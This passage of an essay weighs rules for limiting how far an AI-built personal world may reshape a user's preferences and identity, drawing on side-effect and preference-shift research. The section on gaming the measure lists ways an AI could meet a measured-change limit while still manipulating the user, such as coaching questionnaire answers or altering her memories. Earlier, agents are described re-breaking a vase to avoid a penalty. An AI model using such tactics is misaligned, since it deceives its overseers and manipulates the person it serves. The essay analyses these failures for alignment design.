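If the limit were 500 lost links, Ines would be far below it on the second view and far above it on the third. A designer therefore has to choose a theory before writing the rule.

Even after choosing a theory of identity, whoever writes the rule must choose how to measure change. *Constructive Alignment* lists several ways to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, including adding up the separate changes and taking the straight-line distance. Suppose Ines's love of fiction falls by 3 points and her interest in her sister falls by 4. The changes add up to 7, but the straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a limit of 6 forbids the change under the first measure and allows it under the second.

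Both measures also give a point of interest in fiction the same weight as a point of interest in Ines's sister. The paper divides preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and commitments to values, so a designer could give the deeper layers more weight. But all its measures compare only preferences, so if Ines forgot her whole childhood and still wanted exactly the same things, her measured distance would be zero.

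### Freezing her preferences

The simplest rule allows no change in what a person wants. The AI learns what Ines wants at thirty and keeps her wanting it. To do this, the AI has to interfere a lot, because many other things can change her.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to cross the room, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. But if it is penalised whenever anyone makes the starting state unreachable, it takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. Similarly, an AI that had to keep Ines's preferences fixed would have a reason to shield her from a bereavement, or from any argument with her sister that might teach her something.

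Frozen preferences would also leave little room for growth, so *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that the AI should update its model of the user's values quickly. Ines would no longer be tied to her old preferences, but she would also lose the protection, because the AI would start optimising for the gardener's tastes as soon as it had produced them.

### Capping the total and capping the step

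A less rigid rule lets Ines change, but caps how much. The cap can apply to how far she gets from her starting self, or to how far she moves in any one step. Suppose we can measure her changes in units, and the AI gains by moving her one unit per step in the same direction. The total cap is 20 units and the step cap is 1 unit.

| Step | Distance under the total cap | Distance under the step cap |
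|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 21 | 20 | 21 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |

The total cap stops the change at step 20. Under the step cap, Ines is 100 units from where she started by step 100, even though no step has broken the rule.

The step cap works better against random change. If each step were equally likely to go forwards or backwards, 100 steps would leave her an average of about 8 units from her starting point. But an AI that gains from moving her in one direction has no reason to vary the direction.

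The total cap also has faults. It lets the AI use all 20 units in a single step, so it needs a step cap as well. It also counts changes the AI didn't cause. At step 21, the AI has to stop the woman from taking a step she came to want over the previous twenty.

It is also hard to say how large the total should be. If we used Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness, Ines would reach the limit after about six and a half years, when half of her original links had lapsed. Ordinary adults also lose strong connectedness to their younger selves, so the AI would be holding her to a standard that hardly anyone outside meets. A looser cap avoids this problem, but no theory of identity specifies how loose it should be.

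*Constructive Alignment* combines a total budget with a "per-step bound", and measures both from a baseline, which is the path the person's preferences would have taken under some comparison policy. As written, the formulas don't quite do what the paper intends:

- The per-step bound limits the gap from the baseline at each moment, not the speed of change. If the baseline Ines stayed as she was, a bound of 1 would keep the real Ines within one unit of her starting point for ever.
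- The budget adds up the gap at every step. One unit of new fondness for gardening would use up a budget of 20 in twenty steps, even if she never changed again.
- The gap compares averages. An AI that tossed a coin and made her either 20 units keener on gardening or 20 units less keen would produce an average change of zero.

The first two gaps are easy to fix by comparing each step with the one before and penalising only new change. Fixing the third would require applying the limit to every likely outcome, not just the average. The paper presents its mathematics as a sketch, but a real AI that exploited any of these gaps would still be obeying its rule.

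### Allowing only what would have happened anyway

Ines would have changed in an ordinary life too, so a designer might compare her with the woman she would have become without the AI. Age, grief and luck could then change her as usual, but the AI would not be allowed to add any changes of its own.

Carroll and colleagues examined a strict version of this rule in their 2024 paper. The AI may satisfy a person's preferences only if it leaves them to develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. The rule also excludes good influence, which is the purpose of a teacher or a therapist.

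They propose a looser test, which permits influence only if the result is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If Ines would otherwise have stayed at her desk, a plan that improved her sleep might pass, but the garden would not, because the novelist rates it lower than the desk. They concede that doing nothing may again be the only policy permitted.

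The life she would have had may also be a bad one. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If Ines would have started drinking heavily at forty, the strict rule requires her AI to allow it, or even cause it.

A penalty for departing from that course could be even worse. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off, but after collecting it, the agent puts the vase back to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. If an AI helped Ines to stop drinking and was then penalised for every sober year she would not otherwise have had, it would have the same reason to get her drinking again.

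Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at just the last step. The agent is then penalised once for each act and gains nothing by reversing it. But this comparison misses delayed effects, since a charming neighbour who moves in on Monday changes nothing about Ines on Monday. They therefore project both situations forward, with the agent inactive from then on, and compare what follows. With a suitable measure of distance, their agents avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in these small worlds. But if the method were used to limit Ines's AI, it would compare her at each step with the woman she had just become, so permitted changes could still add up.

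Since doing nothing has no clear meaning in a tailored world, the AI might have to run a copy of Ines through fifty ordinary years to learn how she would have changed. But if the copy were conscious, someone would have to live those years, including the drinking, to provide a comparison.

### Asking her after time away

A designer could also let Ines judge the changes, but only after a period in which the AI has no influence on her. She might spend three months of every year outside with her sister and then go through a list of what had changed. The AI would keep the changes she approved and stop supporting the rest.

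Time away helps with tastes that need constant encouragement. Suppose her fondness for gardening halves with each month away from the neighbour. After three months an eighth of it remains, and she can judge the garden much as she would have at thirty. A taste that no longer needs encouragement won't fade like this. Time away would then show that the taste had lasted, but not whether the AI had produced it by fair means.

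*Constructive Alignment* includes a limit based on endorsement, but the endorsement comes from the person as she is at the end, with no time away. A contented gardener would therefore pass the test easily.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, offers criteria that could help someone go through Ines's list. It counts a change of mind as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. A change can count as distortion only if it comes from the AI's influence within the interaction under review. These criteria are sensible for a single conversation, but each of Ines's six agreements on the way from her desk to her garden might pass.

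The breaks would have to start early. After fifty years inside, Ines would find the ordinary world strange and might have lost her sister, so she could approve of the garden mainly because she was homesick for it. Rejecting a change also doesn't reverse it. If she came out at sixty and wished she still loved fiction, the AI could stop praising her roses, but she would have to learn to love fiction again.

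### Putting a price on change

Some researchers use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Krakovna and colleagues argue that limits are too rigid as a general way to prevent side effects, because an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. Their agent earns its usual reward minus a multiple of its distance from the baseline, so a large enough benefit can justify some change.

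Carroll and colleagues applied a similar idea to people's preferences in 2022. They define certain preference shifts as "safe" and penalise a recommender for departing from them. One safe reference is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Training rewards the recommender according to how well its choices suit the user's current preferences and both sets of reference preferences.

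They tested this on the simulated users described earlier, with recommenders that aimed at long-term engagement.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and made the recommendations suit users' initial preferences. This shows that the method can work where the designers know how preferences change, but the researchers haven't tried it on real people. They also warn that a system designed only to minimise distance from initial preferences would act to keep people static.

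Over a long life, a small change in the size of the penalty can reverse the AI's choice. In the earlier example, *n* years that turn Ines into a gardener score 9*n* − 12 by the tastes she holds at each moment and 3*n* by her initial tastes, while *n* years at the desk score 6*n* by both. If the AI gives the two scores equal weight, gardening totals 12*n* − 12 and the desk totals 12*n*, so it leaves her at the desk however far ahead it plans. If it gives the score by her initial tastes nine-tenths of the weight of the other, gardening totals 11.7*n* − 12 and the desk totals 11.4*n*. Gardening then has the higher total after forty years, so an AI planning fifty years ahead would move the neighbour in.

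### A stable model of a changing person

One recent proposal looks like the rule we want. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes personal agents that act for their users over long periods. For example, an agent might notice that a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks ago to attend, and look for a later departure. To make such decisions, the agent keeps an "identity representation" of the user, with one part for fairly stable traits, such as values and attitudes to risk, and another for knowledge and experience.

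In an appendix dated, like the rest of the paper, November 2026, they add an identity stability condition:

*D*(*I*ₜ, *Ĩ*ₜ) ≤ δ.

*I*ₜ is the agent's representation of the user at time *t*, and δ is the largest distance allowed. *Ĩ*ₜ is never clearly defined, but it seems to stand for the user's actual identity at that time. The condition is meant to prevent "drift, collapse, or unintended identity substitution" by keeping the representation a faithful and stable proxy for the user.

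So the condition constrains a model of the user, not the user. If Ines moves 100 units from her starting self and the model moves with her, the distance between her and the model stays zero. If the model lags behind, the agent can meet the condition by correcting the model, but it could also do so by making Ines more like the model.

That isn't a fault in an assistant, since one that booked trips for the woman Ines was ten years ago would be useless. Wu and colleagues also call their formalisation optional. But a company could meet this condition perfectly without knowing whether its users were turning into different people.

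### Memories, undo buttons and exits

A designer could add some protections that don't depend on an overall distance. A memory floor would guarantee that certain memories never disappear, like the 10,000 protected episodes in the earlier full-memory example. This would preserve some direct links to Ines's past and give her material for her life story. It would work better if she chose the episodes at thirty, because an AI that only had to keep a certain number could keep the dull ones. But a memory floor doesn't protect what she cares about, as Peer's case shows.

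Yampolskiy's undo button is more useful for a regretted action than for a changed value. Ines, now a gardener, doesn't want to become a novelist again, so she won't press it. Loading an old copy of her raises the question of whether anyone survives the reset. Leading her back gradually avoids that question, but reversing a change of 20 units at one unit a step would take 20 steps, and the AI would be shaping her against her present wishes throughout.

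A right to leave is worth little to a person who has no life to go back to. Krakovna and colleagues compare two measures of reversibility that help to show why. The first depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Once it can't, the penalty is at its maximum, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. The second averages the loss of reachability over all the states that the agent could otherwise have reached.

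Suppose ten kinds of life are open to Ines at thirty. One plan closes off only her old life as a novelist, and another closes off that life and five more. Both plans score 1 on the first measure, but they score 0.1 and 0.6 on the second, which therefore still gives the AI a reason to keep the other lives open. For a life to count as open, Ines would need money, skills and people outside who still knew her, as well as the freedom to leave.

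*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and the chance to contest what it does. A tailored world would need the strongest form of all four. But ways to undo changes or leave protect Ines only if she wants to use them. The AI could keep her inside without blocking the exit, by making her lose interest in leaving. This is a good reason to schedule her time outside instead of waiting for her to ask.

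### How an AI could game the measure

An AI that maximises satisfaction under a limit on *measured* change will tend to favour changes that the measure misses. As *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) observes, measurable proxies come apart from the goals behind them when systems optimise for the proxies. Ines's AI could stay within its limit in several ways:

- If the measure counts links, the AI can preserve 950 trivial ones, such as where the teapot is, and let the 50 that concern her sister go.
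- If it uses a questionnaire, the AI can encourage her to keep giving the old answers.
- If it compares her with the woman she would have become anyway, the AI can predict that she would have become a gardener. The distance then falls to zero without any change in Ines.
- If it relies on her memory of what she used to be like, the AI can have her neighbours alter that memory.

Unintended estimation errors can also hide a change. Carroll and colleagues tested their scores with a model that inferred users' preferences from their choices. For the recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a score of 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. By the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, it estimated 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. The harmful recommender therefore looked mildly beneficial, although nobody had trained it to distort the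 estimates.

The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher. When Carroll and colleagues trained a penalised recommender entirely on the model's estimates, its true total was 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved with perfect information. So an imperfect measure can be good enough in a simple setting. But a superintelligent AI with fifty years to study one person would have far more opportunity to find the measure's errors.

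The obvious precaution is to have someone other than the AI do the measuring. That person could hold a sealed record of Ines at thirty, choose the questions and change them from time to time. Yampolskiy's outside reviewers would be more useful if they had known her before she entered. Her sister could say whether the calls had become perfunctory, which a count of calls would not show.

### Which rule suits which view

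On the biological approach, Ines needs none of the five rules to keep her numerical identity. The AI only has to keep her body alive, and anything else we want to protect belongs to her narrative identity or her well-being.

Someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough to preserve identity should choose the step cap. On this view, a person can change by a hundred units in a hundred small steps and remain the same person, provided the changes also have the right kind of cause. This will satisfy few people who worry about the gardener, but they are then objecting to the continuity theory itself.

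The total cap fits the view that direct connections matter. If they matter in degrees, as Parfit thought, a sharp limit at 20 units is arbitrary, and a penalty that grows with distance fits better. A sharp limit makes more sense on Lewis's view that a person ends once connectedness is gone.

On a narrative theory, Ines has to be able to make the changes part of a story she tells for herself. Approval after time away comes closest to testing this, especially when combined with a memory floor. She can't explain how she came to love gardens if she has forgotten the desk.

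If identity is a further fact, nobody can check whether any rule preserves it. In that case, the cautious choice is to allow only the kinds of changes that happen in an ordinary life, for the same reason that it was cautious to keep the living body.

Freezing Ines's preferences doesn't fit any of these views, because none of them requires a person to keep wanting the same things. It would suit someone who thought that only her wants at thirty counted towards her well-being, but they would still have to explain why they chose that age.
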